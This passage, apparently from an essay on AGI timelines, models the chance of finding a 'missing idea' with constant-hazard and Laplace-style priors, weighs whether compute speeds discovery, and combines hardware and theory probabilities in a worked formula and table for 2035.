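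Forecasters name dates anyway. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis by Armstrong and Sotala, which found that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked, though the data were limited. Yudkowsky criticized Cotra's forecast on similar grounds. Her median was 32 years away when she published it.

A date that keeps receding looks like a bias, but it could also be a correct answer. Suppose that somebody has a 3 per cent chance of finding the missing idea each year, and that failed attempts tell us nothing about where it is. The median wait is then

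$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.97} \approx 23 \text{ years}$$

and it remains 23 years however long people have already been looking. Someone who reported this honestly in 1980, 2000 and 2020 would have given three different dates and been consistent throughout.

The difficulty is in choosing the 3 per cent. One starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after $n$ failures in a row, the chance of success on the next try is $1/(n+2)$. If continual learning is the missing idea, 37 years have passed since the research of 1989 without a full solution, and the rule gives

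$$\frac{1}{39} \approx 2.6\%$$

for the next year and about 19 per cent for the next nine.

Laplace's rule also implies a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year, which is far too high for a hard problem. If a forecaster instead starts with a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the figure for the next nine years falls to about 6 per cent. A 2021 Open Philanthropy report by Davidson discusses starting points of this kind, which he called semi-informative priors because they rest on a little general knowledge and no detailed theory of the problem.

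The result also depends on counting each year as one attempt. The number of researchers has grown so much that a year in the 2020s contains far more attempts than a year in the 1990s. If research effort doubled every nine years, the next nine years would contain about as much effort as all the years since 1989, and applying Laplace's rule to effort would give a chance of roughly one half. Extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, as Sandberg feared, in which case the chance would be between 19 and 50 per cent. Because the estimate varies this much, the method is useful mainly for ruling out confidence in either direction.

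### Whether compute can buy ideas

If more compute speeds up discovery, the growth of hardware is also evidence about theoretical progress. Shulman argued this in reply to Yudkowsky. Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, and in his view people usually develop a new approach once they have enough compute to experiment with it.

Mark Xu, another participant in the discussion, proposed a mechanism in which each algorithm has a range of compute where adding more helps a lot, and beyond that range the returns fall sharply. In his account, a new algorithm performs much like the old one at small scale, and its main advantage is that it extends the range. Much of this fits the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM was tiny at the scale of the 1990s. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the argument requires people to always find the best algorithm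 for a given amount of compute soon after they can afford it. She doubted that one smooth relationship between compute and performance would hold across very different algorithms.

Her doubt is reasonable. Xu's account is also hard to reconcile with Cotra's report, which gives most weight to networks of the 2020 type. If those networks are about to leave their useful range, their successor may need a substantially different amount of compute. Continual learning is also a counterexample so far, because the compute available to researchers has grown immensely since 1989 without producing a full solution.

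The newer version of the argument relies on automated research. In the updated Davidson model, algorithmic efficiency improves by six to seven orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation. This would make almost any estimate of the compute needed irrelevant, but it happens only after AI can already do the research. Before then, AI is likely to help most with the parts of research that resemble steady work. *Takeoff speeds update* cites interviews in which AI researchers disagreed about dates but agreed that automation would start with software engineering and help less with forming hypotheses.

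The gain from faster engineering is limited. If engineering takes half the time needed to find an idea and thinking takes the other half, instantaneous engineering only doubles the pace, so a yearly chance of 3 per cent would become about 6 per cent. Easier experiments might also improve the thinking by letting people try ideas they would otherwise have dismissed, and then the gain would be larger.

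### A combined estimate

The pieces fit into one short formula. Let $h$ be the chance that hardware is sufficient by a given date, $s$ the chance that no idea is missing, and $r$ the yearly chance of finding the idea if one is. Over nine years, the chance of AGI is

$$h \times \left[\,s + (1-s)\left(1-(1-r)^9\right)\right]$$

Take nine years from now, to 2035, with invented values of 80 per cent for $h$, 60 per cent for $s$ and 3 per cent for $r$. The chance of finding a missing idea in nine years is $1 - 0.97^9$, or about 24 per cent, so the total is

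$$0.8 \times (0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.24) \approx 56\%$$

Someone who agrees about everything except $s$, and puts it at 30 per cent, gets

$$0.8 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.24) \approx 37\%$$

The table shows how the answer changes with the rate of discovery, keeping hardware at 80 per cent:

| Chance that no idea is missing | 1% a year | 3% a year | 9% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51% | 56% | 66% |
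| 30% | 29% | 37% | 56% |
| 10% | 14% | 25% | 49% |

A person who doubts current methods but expects research to go three times faster arrives at the same probability for 2035, 56 per cent, as the person who trusts those methods. They would still disagree about nearly everything that happens before 2035. Better knowledge of hardware changes the probability less, since raising $h$ from 80 to 95 per cent lifts the doubter's 37 per cent only to 44.

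The median date is the year in which the total passes 50 per cent. For the person with $s$ at 60 per cent, that happens before the end of the nine years. For the person with $s$ at 30 per cent, it happens after about 20 years, around 2047, if the chance of sufficient hardware stays at 80 per cent. Their disagreement about theory therefore moves the median date by more than a decade.

The calculation also assumes that only one idea is missing. Suppose two are, and nobody can start on the second until someone has found the first. At 3 per cent a year for each, the chance of finding both within nine years is about 3 per cent, and the doubter's total drops from 37 to 26 per cent. Allowing two years to turn a discovery into a working system has a smaller effect, lowering the two totals to 54 and 35 per cent.

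Multiplying by $h$ assumes that hardware and ideas are independent, and there are good reasons to think they aren't. If Shulman is right, people find ideas faster when compute is plentiful. But a shortage could also help, by pushing researchers to look for methods that need less compute. With $h$ at 80 per cent and a 70 per cent chance that somebody has a method by 2035, the chance of having both could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if the two overlap as little as possible, to 70 per cent, if they overlap as much as possible. For the doubter the range is 27 to 47 per cent.

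Those limits still treat $h$ as a fixed number, but it can't be fixed while an idea is missing. The 80 per cent has to refer to some amount of compute, which the forecaster will have taken from the brain or from current models. A new method might need a thousand times more, or only a thousandth as much, in which case the hardware has been ready for years. A more careful forecaster would use two values of $h$, one for current methods and a much less certain one for a method that nobody has described.
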